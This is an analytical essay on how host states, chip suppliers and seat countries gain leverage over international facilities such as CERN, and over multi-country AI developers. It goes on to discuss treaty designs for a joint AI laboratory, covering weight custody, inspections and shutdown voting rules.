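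Barton then let the two governments agree to take the whole value of the work in tax, with the company dividing its production equally between them. A government that breaks the deal by taxing slightly less gets all the production for one year but nothing after that, because the other government retaliates. The deal therefore lasts if both governments value next year's revenue at least half as much as this year's, which isn't a demanding condition. A company that expects such a deal has no reason to pay for more spare capacity.

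In *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, Horn and Wolinsky (1988) found a similar pattern in a model of two groups of workers and one employer. The groups form a joint union if the employer can replace one with the other, and separate unions if it needs both. If host states behave like these workers, they have most reason to unite against an organization when its sites are interchangeable, such as data centres that can run the same AI model.

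### The obsolescing bargain

Leverage also shifts toward the host once an organization has built something it can't move. Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" between companies and host governments in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it works. A mining company that hasn't chosen a country yet can ask several governments for good terms. Once the company has dug the mine, the government can raise the company's taxes or even take the mine, and the company can't leave without abandoning what it has built.

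Governments did nationalize many foreign mines and oil companies in the early 1970s, but the theory works less well for factories. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and didn't find the same built-in shift of power towards the host. Factories are generally easier to move than mines, and a company that keeps bringing in new technology remains useful to the host. In Mexico, foreign carmakers gained bargaining power after they arrived, because local firms came to depend on them.

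Allies can also help a company in a dispute with its host government. When Chile nationalized two American copper companies in 1971, Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, received nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, received nothing. Eden and colleagues concluded that companies and governments keep renegotiating over many policies, and that power can shift in either direction.

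A large telescope, like a mine, is hard to move, but its host also wants the science to continue. The European Southern Observatory (ESO), an international organization that then had eight European members, was in this position in Chile. In 1988 the Chilean government gave it the land around a mountain called Paranal on condition that it started building a telescope there within five years. In 1993, with work well advanced, a Chilean family sued, claiming it had owned the peak. By February 1995, ESO had committed about 70% of the telescope's expected cost of 570 million German marks (ESO, 1995).

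ESO's *Violation of International Law on Paranal* (1995) reported that on 30 March a Chilean court official arrived with police and forced entry to enforce an order to stop work. The courts had issued the order even though the government had supported ESO's claim to immunity. A host state's courts can therefore block a site even when its government doesn't want them to.

Less than three weeks later, Chile and ESO signed an agreement that gave Chilean astronomers up to 10% of the observing time on all ESO's telescopes in the country. ESO also accepted freedom of association and collective bargaining for its Chilean staff. The police action can't fully explain these terms, because the two sides had already initialled an amendment with similar ones in late 1994. ESO also had some leverage, and warned that respect for its immunity was vital to its continued presence (ESO 1995). The Los Angeles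 Times (1994) noted that Chile's lead in southern astronomy might suffer if ESO took the new telescope abroad.

ESO still operates telescopes at both Paranal and La Silla, its older Chilean site (ESO, 2026). The terms shifted in Chile's favour after ESO had invested, but only within limits both sides could accept.

A company has the most freedom to choose a site before construction starts. CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider is still at that stage, but CERN can't credibly threaten to build it in, say, Spain, because it wants the collider next to its existing laboratory. WRS reported that some French communes have set conditions for the project. It is sensible for them to do so now, because they would have much less to withhold once construction had started.

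### How France and CERN settled a tax dispute

France's 1972 status agreement exempts CERN from direct taxes, but not from the registration duties that buyers of French property pay. In a 1983 letter, the French tax authorities nevertheless told CERN that its pension fund wouldn't have to pay these duties on its investments in property there.

France withdrew the concession in 1991, arguing that the fund had become a separate legal person. In 1997, the tribunal that hears CERN's staff disputes ruled that the fund was still part of CERN. France accepted this in 2000, but only for direct taxes, and its note to CERN did not mention that the duties still applied. CERN had in any case always maintained that France couldn't cancel the 1983 letter on its own.

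CERN paid no duty on 16 of 17 purchases between 1984 and 2008, according to the French government's 2014 bill on the settlement. CERN hadn't followed the official procedure for requesting exemptions. The dispute became serious in 2008, when CERN bought two buildings in Paris and France wanted 1.2 million euros in duties.

CERN and France signed a pair of agreements on 11 April 2013. CERN would pay the duties on the Paris buildings, and France would offset the cost with a contribution to CERN. France also exempted CERN's future purchases of official premises, but not space for restaurants, accommodation or childcare. Gaymard explained in a 2016 report to the National Assembly that neither agreement would have been acceptable without the other. The Assembly gave final approval to the exemption on 17 March 2016, a quarter of a century after France tried to withdraw the original concession.

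CERN in effect got its money back, and France established that the duties had been payable. France probably gained more on the principle, because buildings the pension fund buys purely as investments don't seem to count as official premises.

France's leverage over the LHC played no visible part in this dispute. Stopping a collider over 1.2 million euros would have been absurd, and France had its own reasons to settle. The government admitted that the dispute was hurting its position within CERN, and Pintat's 2015 report to the Senate added that France wanted to protect its image as a host of many international organizations. A host that wants to protect its reputation will often prefer a face-saving payment to a confrontation. But this was a small dispute between friendly parties, so it is weak evidence of what a host would do if it believed its security was at stake.

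### Hosts and voters

A host's leverage is different from a member's voting power. Chile had no vote in ESO because it wasn't a member, but it could stop work at Paranal. When Senator Pintat presented the tax agreement, another senator complained that paying about 15% of CERN's budget gave France no extra weight in its Council.

Other members can also use their votes and money against the hosts. In June 1994, 17 member states voted to approve the LHC, five of them subject to confirmation by their governments, according to CERN. Germany and Britain held back. A British minister told the House of Lords that they first wanted to settle the finances, especially an extra payment from the host states (Hansard, 1994). By November they were asking France and Switzerland for 290 million Swiss francs, a tenth of the construction cost, arguing that hosts of large international facilities normally paid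 such a share (Hansard, 1994).

The Council approved the LHC that December, after the hosts promised voluntary contributions. Europhysics News put these at about 200 million francs, roughly two thirds of what Germany and Britain had wanted. France and Switzerland controlled the land, but they had the most to lose if the machine wasn't built, and Germany and Britain took advantage of this.

The Council also introduced a "double majority" rule for certain financial decisions. These needed the support of most member states, and those states together had to pay at least 70% of the budget (CERN, 1994). Germany paid 22.5%, so it could block such a decision with partners that paid just over 7.5%. The rule gave France extra influence because it was a large contributor, but it gave neither host extra influence for having CERN on its territory.

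### When is another host worth having?

The best argument for having more hosts is that an organization can move its work from one to another. This option gives it leverage only if the other site is nearly ready to take over, and spare capacity is expensive. CERN's members seem very unlikely to pay for a second LHC just to have more bargaining power with France.

Complementary sites also give each host a strong reason to object if another host stops the work. If France stopped the collider, Switzerland would lose the benefits of the LHC too, so France would have to weigh a quarrel with Switzerland as well as one with CERN. More hosts can also mean more political support. Denmark, which hosts the ESS data centre, agreed to pay for much more of ESS than that centre, and splitting the SKA between Australia and South Africa kept both countries in the project.

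However, every host the organization needs adds another government, and often another set of local authorities, that can delay its plans. Separate national rules also cause trouble even when nobody wants a confrontation. The long delays over CERN's rules for contractors and rescue crews arose partly because no single government was responsible for the whole site.

For an organization that needs all its sites, these disadvantages probably outweigh any gain in bargaining power, so it should have another reason for adding a host. CERN had one in 1965, when its new storage rings could only go on the French side.

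## Which states have power over an AI developer with computing sites in several countries?

An AI developer needs land, electricity and permits, as CERN does, but it can move its most valuable possession, the trained model, much more easily than CERN could move a collider. A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can send to another country in under half an hour. The chips and power supply are much harder to replace.

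A developer uses its chips mainly for training, in which a model processes huge amounts of data and adjusts its weights, and for serving, in which the finished model answers users. Any country with enough chips and a copy of the weights can serve the model. Training is harder to divide because the chips have to keep exchanging results.

### How far can one training run be spread?

Developers usually divide a training run between sites through data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The sites combine their results before starting the next step, which may be only seconds later.

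Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* modelled a 10-gigawatt training run divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States. A 4,800-kilometre fibre network would connect them at 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second. Training would take at most 5% longer than on a single campus, and the network would add less than 1% to construction costs.

Splitting a training run across an ocean would be harder. Epoch AI gives the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, as 200 terabits per second. At that speed, each exchange between sites would take nearly six seconds for Epoch AI's hypothetical model of 72 trillion weights, while processing each batch of data would take only about five. Unless the sites could do both at once, the run would take more than twice as long as the processing alone.

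Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method avoids much of this traffic by letting each site train for many steps before it shares an update. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev et al., 2026) reports that a newer version trained a model with 12 billion weights across several parts of the United States at about the same speed as in a single data centre. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 times slower, but the comparison favours the new method because nobody had reserved extra network capacity for data parallelism.

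Douillard's (2026) summary of the work, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the links carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second and the old one needed 198. Models trained in the two ways scored 64.1% and 64.4% on standard tests.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model on supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, up to 7,400 kilometres apart. The model performed noticeably worse than one trained only on the Dutch machine, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 34.7 compared with 28.2. In a separate test on the Finnish machine, exchanging and saving weights took 32% of the time when the sites shared updates every 100 steps, but 5.7% when they did so every 1,000.

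Developers can even train models over ordinary internet connections. In *Agora* (2026), Pluralis Research trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 330 contributors' machines, at 63% of the efficiency of a centralized system. But such projects are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading developers this decade, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*

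All these experimental models were small by commercial standards, so they are better evidence that a training run can cross borders than that a leading developer would choose to do this. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus if they can get enough power for it, because a single campus is simpler to run and needs permits from fewer authorities. Some newer parts of training are easier to spread across sites, such as having a model attempt thousands of tasks and learn from the results.

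### When can one site replace another?

AI sites are complementary when a training run is too big for any one of them. Microsoft, for example, has connected its data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility (*Infinite scale*, 2025). In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager calls this "a network of sites supporting that one job".

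Even so, AI sites rarely depend on each other as much as the two sides of the LHC do. If a site drops out of an ordinary training run, the developer can usually restart from a saved copy with fewer chips and finish later. With the newer DiLoCo method, the other sites don't have to stop. In Palanciyan and colleagues' experiment, the American and Finnish machines trained together and then dropped out, and the Dutch one continued alone.

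*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated four sites training a tiny model. The model's final error hardly changed when each site missed 2% of the exchanges between sites, but it rose by about 16% when each missed a fifth to a quarter of them in long outages. A host state that cut a site's power for an afternoon would therefore have little effect on such a run, but cutting it for weeks could do real damage.

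| Activity | Can the developer spread it? | What happens if one country's site closes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, with fast links or infrequent exchanges | The run slows down, or stops until engineers restart it |
| Serving users | Easily | Other sites take over if they have spare chips |
| Storing weights | Very easily | Other copies remain |
| Research staff | Partly | Staff can move if another country gives them visas |
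| Corporate seat | No, though the company can have foreign subsidiaries | The company has to reorganize under another country's law |

### What can each state withhold?

The state that hosts a data centre controls its land, building permits and connection to the electricity grid. CFG's *AI data centres in Europe*, a proposal from a Brussels think tank, reports that permits take more than two years in most EU countries. Once the centre is running, the host can cut off its power or send in inspectors. Unlike CERN, a company has no headquarters agreement to keep officials out, so police with a warrant can enter its data centre.

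The state where the developer has its seat has power over the company itself. Its courts can give orders to the directors, who also control the foreign sites. The seat can also affect what the company may buy. Under American rules described in JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a business may need a licence for advanced chips because its parent company is headquartered in a restricted place, so opening a subsidiary elsewhere doesn't avoid the requirement.

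States also have power over people. They can refuse a researcher a visa or prosecute an employee who reveals secrets. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export to that colleague's country.

A state with many customers can influence a developer even if it hosts none of the developer's data centres. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer models on the European market, wherever they are based. The European Commission can ask a company to withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. The company can keep running the model elsewhere, but it loses its European income.

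The state that controls the supply of chips can affect every site at once. The most advanced AI chips are mostly American designs, and the United States requires licences to export them to many countries. It restricted sales even to some EU members under rules it has since scrapped, according to CFG.

This power works more slowly than a host's. Chips stop immediately if an electricity company cuts the supply, but chips already installed keep working after an export ban. The ban affects the developer when it needs to replace or add chips. CFG suggests building location checks into chips to reassure the United States that buyers aren't smuggling them to China. That might make exports easier to approve, but it would also let the supplier monitor chips after delivery.

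### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, a data-centre project near Abu Dhabi, shows how a supplier can set terms for a host. The Emirati company G42 is leading construction, and the project's partners include OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The project is the 1-gigawatt first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which the UAE and US presidents unveiled in May 2025 under an agreement between their governments, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

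The United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for American chips, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). So the country providing the land had to make promises about its foreign policy and its investments abroad.

In July 2026 the United States relaxed its controls on chip exports to the United Arab Emirates. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirati government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and approved American companies in the country can now receive advanced chips without individual licences. But the American authorities must approve recipients by name, according to *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

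The approval is also temporary, and expires for both G42 and Core42 on 6 April 2027 unless the authorities give notice otherwise, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The expiry gives the United States an opportunity to ask for more. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reported that G42 has nine months to "become American", a period that would end at about the same time. If that means moving its seat to the United States, the US government would gain power over the company as well as its supplies.

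The Emirates also has a strong position because it controls the land and the power supply, and its national security adviser controls G42. Emirati law applies to data on the site by default, but American courts can order American companies to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad.

Iran has no legal authority over Stargate UAE, but it may be able to stop the project by force. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Reuters reported that officials now want to spread the later phases of the campus across the country. That would make it harder for one attack to destroy the whole project, but every site would still have the same host state and chip supplier.

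*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, are complete. That is a fifth of Stargate UAE's capacity and 4% of the planned campus's.

### More copies, more places to steal them

If a developer keeps copies of its model's weights in three countries, no single host can take the model away by closing a data centre. But each host's government, police and soldiers can reach the copy in their country, and so can anyone who bribes a technician there. CFG warns that models are easy to steal without strict protection, because they are essentially large arrays of numbers.

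Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody steals or seizes the copy of a model at any one site, independently of the others. With three sites, the chance that at least one copy is taken is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, while the chance that all three are taken is about 0.01%. Extra copies therefore make a developer much less likely to lose its model entirely, but more likely to lose control of it.

The harm from a leak is also permanent. A host that closes a data centre can let it reopen after a deal, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen file. Urenco's partners had the same problem after A. Q. Khan left Amsterdam with their centrifuge designs.

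Encryption protects stored model weights, but chips normally have to decrypt them to use them. Some chips can hide the weights from other software during use, but this may not stop a government that holds the hardware for months.

A developer could instead divide the weights so that no country held a complete model, roughly as Agora split its model among its contributors. This would make the model harder to steal than if each site had a full copy. But the sites would be harder to replace, and any host could stop the model from working if no other country had a copy of its part. The developer has to decide which danger is greater, and for a model that could help somebody build weapons, it is probably theft.

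### Whose law governs the data?

A country can store data in another country and still control who has access to it. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed a treaty on a "data embassy", a protected area in a Luxembourg data centre where Estonia keeps copies of important government databases, such as its land and population registers. Estonia owns the servers, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the area or search the data without Estonia's consent.

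This is much like CERN's inviolability, except that it protects a state's property. Luxembourg still controls the surrounding territory and could make the site unusable, but Estonia would lose only a backup as long as its systems at home were working.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which it published for consultation in April 2025, would extend the idea to commercial computing. It describes three kinds of hub:

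- a private hub, which a foreign government would use for itself under its own law;
- an extended hub, which a company would operate under a foreign country's law, based on an agreement between the two governments;
- a virtual hub, where a service provider's customers could have their data governed by the law of an approved foreign state.

The draft could reassure a foreign bank that Saudi courts wouldn't make the final decisions about its data. It would be less help to an AI developer worried about its electricity, which Saudi Arabia would still supply. The protection would also depend on Saudi Arabia keeping its promise during a serious dispute.

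The EU is planning large computing sites called AI gigafactories, which need no special legal status because EU law would already apply to them. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for seven of them, according to The Good Lobby (2026). The plan combines 10 billion euros of public money with a target of 20 billion from private investors. Bidding closed on 12 November, and the Commission should announce the winners in early 2027.

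Bidders for the EU's AI gigafactories could propose a site in one country or a project across several. EU data protection law would apply in every host country, but each country would keep control of its own permits and electricity grid. The EU wants the gigafactories to reduce its dependence on American and Chinese computing, but it is designing each one to hold more than 100,000 advanced chips. Unless European companies can make those chips, the United States will also have leverage over the sites.

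| Arrangement | Main law governing the data | Who could stop operation |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | Emirati, with American court orders for American companies | The Emirates quickly; the United States gradually, through chips |
| Estonia's data embassy | Estonian | Estonia, or Luxembourg by making the site unusable |
| Saudi draft law | Foreign law, depending on the hub | The operator, or Saudi Arabia through land and power |
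| EU gigafactories | EU law and the host country's law | The host country quickly; chip suppliers gradually |

### A developer in Canada, Norway and Japan

Suppose a developer called Tern has its seat in Canada and one data centre each in Canada, Norway and Japan. Each centre has 100,000 American chips. Tern uses 180,000 of the 300,000 chips for training and the rest for serving users. The chips last four years, so it replaces a quarter of them every year.

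First, Norway closes its site and keeps the chips. Tern loses no models because it has copies of its weights in the other two countries. It moves its Norwegian users to the remaining sites, which leaves 80,000 chips for training instead of 180,000, so a run that should have taken 100 days takes 225. After two years, Tern opens a replacement site in another country with new American chips.

Now suppose Norway does nothing, but the United States stops selling chips to Tern just after this year's delivery. This has no effect at first. Then a quarter of the original chips wear out each year in all three countries.

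| Chips in use | Norway closes its site | United States stops sales | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Year 2 | 200,000 | 225,000 | 150,000 |
| Year 3 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Year 4 | 300,000 | 75,000 | 50,000 |
| Computing lost over four years | 17% | 38% | 58% |

Norway can do more harm in the first year, and the United States can do much more over four years. If both acted, Tern would lose slightly more than the sum of the two separate losses, because it can't equip a replacement site without American permission. These figures probably understate the supplier's leverage, since Tern's competitors would be buying better chips every year while Tern's grew old.

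The United States would also be worse off, because its companies would lose sales of 75,000 chips a year and Tern might start buying from China. Canada could act faster than either country by ordering Tern's directors to shut down all three sites, though the Norwegian and Japanese governments might try to keep theirs running.

If Tern divided the same 300,000 chips among four countries, it would lose 75,000 chips instead of 100,000 to a closure by one host, but it would lose just as much as before to an American ban.

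## How could an AI body with several host states be governed?

A company such as Tern has to follow each host country's existing laws, but governments that set up a joint AI laboratory could negotiate those rules before they build anything, as France and CERN did in 1965. Several groups have proposed such a laboratory, often calling it a "CERN for AI", though they don't all mean the same thing by it.

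### Four proposals

The earliest and strictest of the four proposals is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, in which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) called for a single, highly secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) Member states would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. The facility would need a neutral location, perhaps Singapore.

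The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants a European AI laboratory that would compete with the leading companies. Its *CERN for AI* (2024) called for about 200,000 advanced chips and 30 to 35 billion euros over three years. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues then suggested in *Building CERN for AI* (2025) that the laboratory be a Joint Undertaking, an EU body that does research with public and private money. They chose this form partly for speed, because an earlier Joint Undertaking for supercomputers was working ten months after it was proposed.

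*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addressed middle powers more widely. Its 29 signatories include researchers at Oxford, RWTH Aachen and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. They argued that countries such as France, Canada and Japan can't keep up alone when the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, but might keep up by pooling chips, researchers and data.

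Forethought, a research group, prefers a commercial model based on Intelsat, an international organization that ran communications satellites. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that people will probably use AGI mainly for business, not for science. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

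| Proposal | Legal form | Members | Sites | Control of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Treaty organization | Open to all states, ideally including the United States and China | One, or a network of fewer than ten laboratories | The facility keeps them secret |
| CFG | EU Joint Undertaking | EU and nearby countries, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada | One research hub and one to five computing campuses | Open release at first, then tighter control as models become more dangerous |
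| Middle-power blueprint | Founders decide | Middle powers | A few core facilities, fewer than the number of members | Founders decide |
| Forethought | Treaty organization that hires AI companies | Nine founders; others can buy shares | Half the computing in the United States, half in other founding states | Each founder holds an encrypted part; six of the nine must agree to unlock them |

In Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. But the draft treaty mentions only the votes, so the United States could in principle make a major decision with the votes of countries that joined later, even if all eight other founders objected.

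None of the four proposals explains which country's law would apply at each site or when the host's police could enter. CFG's legal form partly answers this, because EU bodies normally have privileges and immunities throughout the EU. These wouldn't bind Britain, Switzerland or Canada, so a site in one of those countries would need its own agreement. Forethought's draft treaty also has no rules for a member that wants to leave.

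Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign computing provider could tamper with a model or cut off access, so they want as little computing as possible done outside the member states. But a member state that hosts a site could do the same things.

### One research centre or several sites?

Hoos and Irgens argued in *The European Commission is playing with words* (February 2026) that the EU's planned AI gigafactories are nothing like CERN. They lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories that has campaigned for a single research centre. In their view, CERN succeeded partly because it brought people, money and equipment together in one place. Visiting scientists then took what they had learned back to their own countries. *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), by CESAER, a network of technical universities, summarizes their case as a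 call for more than distributed computing.

The European Commission's scientific advisers Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni had taken the opposite view two years earlier, defending a distributed institute in *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science* (2024). They feared that a central institute would draw the best people away from universities, and noted that reviewers had criticized the centralized governance of Britain's Alan Turing Institute. EMBL's *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025) also favoured a federation of research centres.

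Part of this disagreement is about purpose. Grobert and colleagues wanted to give scientists in every field access to AI, which is a good reason to spread resources out. A laboratory that wants to build one leading model has more reason to concentrate its resources.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes putting the researchers in one city, because there are too few of them to spread out, and the chips elsewhere, on one to five campuses with plenty of land and power. With five campuses, each would have 40,000 chips, enough in 2024 to train models comparable to those that leading companies were then developing. The Centre rejected spreading the chips across every member state because slow links between sites would delay training. Newer training methods such as DiLoCo have since weakened that argument somewhat.

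Hoos also signed the middle-power blueprint, which allows for several core facilities and some distributed computing, so the two camps may disagree less than they seem to. CFG's compromise seems best for a laboratory that builds large models, but it creates the problem of having several host states, which a single centre would avoid.

### Would a joint laboratory distract from binding limits?

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the LessWrong forum by someone who helped draft the Global Call for AI Red Lines, opposes the whole idea. It argues that the realistic version would be a new laboratory two or three generations behind the leading companies, which would do little for safety. The author thinks a version that merged those companies and paused the race would help, but doesn't expect the companies to agree.

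The post recommends a treaty that bans the most dangerous developments, followed by an agency to check compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. The EU followed this order with its AI Act, which it passed before officials had settled every technical threshold. This recommendation rests on the assumption that the main obstacle to safe AI is a lack of political will and enforcement rather than of research.

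Chatham House, the London think tank, raises a milder form of the same concern. A laboratory that concentrated on technical fixes could draw attention away from regulation and public accountability. If it didn't have the most capable models, it would also depend on companies to tell it about theirs.

Supporters reply that inspection and joint development belong together. The former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that one project with a clear lead could take its time over safety, and that the best security and safety engineers currently work for rival companies. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he added that inspectors alone wouldn't be enough to prevent international crises over AI. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a campaign group, proposed that only countries that accept inspection be allowed to import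 chips in large quantities, while a joint laboratory did the most advanced training. *Taking control* (2023) combines MAGIC with a worldwide limit on computing, so that the laboratory wouldn't have to race anyone.

This reply works well for MAGIC and Forethought's project, because their members would have to restrict training elsewhere. It is much weaker for CFG's laboratory and the middle-power blueprint, which would add a competitor without limiting existing ones. Those two might still be worth building for economic reasons, but governments shouldn't treat them as a substitute for binding rules.

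### Law, police and inspectors

CERN publishes its results and does no military work. The weights of a leading AI model are secret, valuable and useful to armies, so a founding treaty for an AI laboratory can't simply copy CERN's rules.

The default law is fairly easy to choose if each site lies within one country, as ESA's sites do. The host state's law can apply unless the treaty makes an exception. But a single training run may use every site at once. If a book is lawful training material in one host state but not in another, the laboratory may have to drop it altogether or keep it off some of its machines.

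The treaty should set one copyright and data protection standard for training data. CERN claims to be outside national data protection law, but a laboratory that trains on text by and about millions of people would find that claim hard to defend. The treaty should also settle taxes, because EuroAirport's founders postponed them and their governments took 68 years to agree.

CERN's rule that police need the director's consent to enter is a good starting point. An AI laboratory has even more reason for this rule, since a visitor could leave with a copy of the model weights. Firefighters need an emergency exception like the one in CERN's 2016 rescue agreement.

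Inspectors of an AI body need stronger rights than CERN's regulators or Urenco's partner governments have. CERN normally gets advance notice of visits, which would give a dishonest AI manager time to hide a problem. An AI treaty should create a joint inspection team, with members from every host state, that can enter any site without notice. The team would also have to keep what it saw secret, because each inspector adds to the risk of a leak.

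### One set of safety rules

The laboratory could write its own safety rules and have each host's regulator certify them, as under CERN's radiation agreement. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest rules that tighten as a model becomes more capable. For example, a model that passed a certain level of ability in synthetic biology might need more monitoring and better protection against theft.

Radiation is much easier to regulate in this way. France and Switzerland can both measure a dose in millisieverts, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous an AI model is. Even a limit on computing can quickly become outdated. MAGIC's threshold was 10²⁴ calculations and was expected to fall over time, but Forethought's draft, less than three years later, uses 10²⁷, a thousand times as many. The treaty should let the organization change such numbers without a new round of ratification.

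The treaty should also settle two points that CERN's agreement leaves open. It could prohibit the laboratory from using a model above the threshold until every host had approved the model. If the regulators disagreed, an expert panel could decide within, say, 30 days.

### Staff, contractors and chips

Most technicians and guards would work at one site, so the laboratory wouldn't need a rule as elaborate as CERN's on the preponderant share of a contract. ESS's rule, that people's contracts follow the law of the country where they habitually work, would be enough for nearly everyone. The hosts could copy the special residence permits that France and Switzerland give CERN's staff.

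CERN can welcome a physicist from almost anywhere, but an AI laboratory would have to vet people before they could see the model weights, even if they held those permits. If each host ran its own checks, an engineer might be cleared in one country but wait months for clearance in another. The hosts should agree on one check that they all recognize.

The laboratory would also need an independent tribunal to hear complaints, including those from agency workers such as Waite and Kennedy. Some employees would complain about safety rather than pay, and their evidence might be secret, so the judges would need security clearance too.

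ESA's founding treaty lets equipment move between sites without customs duty. The laboratory would need a similar rule for its chips, but a host state can waive only its own charges and restrictions, not American export licence requirements. Forethought's draft would give members the right to buy advanced chips, which is valuable because the United States would be a member. CFG's proposal and the middle-power blueprint leave the United States out, so their laboratories would need a separate supply agreement with the US government, which would have no vote in them.

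### Custody of the weights

Urenco is a better precedent than CERN here because each partner can veto exports of the technology. But that veto didn't stop Khan, who worked for a subcontractor. CFG's plan carries a similar risk because it would let approved companies hold the weights of some models that are too dangerous to publish.

Unlike Urenco's centrifuge drawings, stored weights can be encrypted with a key that several governments share. With three hosts, each could hold one part of the key, and any two parts could unlock the weights, so no host could open a stored copy alone. Encryption of stored copies wouldn't protect a model in use, so a host that seized a working data centre might not need the key.

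The treaty must also define military use. Britain's request for submarine fuel has raised doubts about what Urenco's founders agreed more than fifty years ago. Military use is even harder to define for AI, because a model that finds security flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an enemy's. If a host wants to keep a right to use the models for defence, the treaty should record that right.

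### Leaving and closing down

ESA's treaty requires a departing host to compensate the agency for property it loses there. This works well for buildings but much less well for chips, which Petropoulos and colleagues expect to last about four years. If a host left when the chips were two years old and paid only what they were then worth, it would owe roughly half their original price. After four years, it might owe nothing for them. Compensation would therefore do little to discourage a host from leaving and keeping an old data centre, though the laboratory would also lose less.

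A host state that leaves the body would have to delete its copy of the weights and return its part of the key. Inspectors could watch this happen, but they couldn't prove that nobody had made another copy. The Treaty of Almelo keeps its secrecy and peaceful-use rules in force after a member leaves, and an AI treaty should do the same.

If CERN's members ever dissolve it, the state where it has its seat must wind it up. Giving one government that job at an AI laboratory could also give that government the model's weights. A joint team should wind up the laboratory instead, and delete the weights unless all the members agree on a new owner. Giving every member a copy would turn one closely guarded model into several national ones, though it might seem fairer.

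### One of three hosts orders a shutdown

Suppose Canada, Finland and South Korea host a joint laboratory with 100,000 chips in each country. A training run has 60 days left. Finnish experts test the unfinished model and conclude that it could help someone design a dangerous virus. Finland orders a shutdown, but Canada and South Korea think the test was flawed and want to continue.

**Each host may stop its own site.** If Finland turns off its chips, the other two sites finish the run in about 90 days. This rule would be sensible for a fire or a break-in at the Finnish data centre, but it does very little about a dangerous model, because a virus can reach Finland from anywhere.

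**Any host may stop all sites.** Finland would get the shutdown it wants, but it could also use this right in a dispute over its electricity bill. Each host would therefore have leverage over the whole laboratory, as each of CERN's hosts has over the LHC.

**The hosts decide jointly.** If a decision needs two of the three hosts, Canada and South Korea outvote Finland and the run continues. But Finland would be unlikely to agree to keep its own site running in these circumstances, and CERN's hosts have never given up their right to protect their own security. A joint decision can therefore determine what happens at the other sites, but probably not at Finland's.

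To compare these rules, suppose that each host has a 70% chance of recognizing a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a safe one, and that the hosts judge independently.

| Rule | Dangerous model: all sites stop | Safe model: all sites stop |
|---|---|---|
| Each host may stop only its own site | 34% | 0.1% |
| Any host may stop all sites | 97% | 27% |
| Two of the three hosts must agree | 78% | 3% |

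If each host controls only its own site, the whole laboratory stops only when all three act. Letting any one host stop the whole laboratory catches far more real dangers but also causes many false alarms. The differences between these arrangements would be smaller if the hosts relied on the same tests, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

A false alarm does much less harm if the shutdown is short, so the best rule would probably let any host stop all sites for 14 days while experts from the three countries repeated the tests. The rule would then let Canada and South Korea vote to restart their own sites, while Finland could keep its site closed. If each host could use this power once a year, the laboratory would lose at most 42 days a year, or about 12% of its working time. That would limit what a host could gain by threatening a shutdown.

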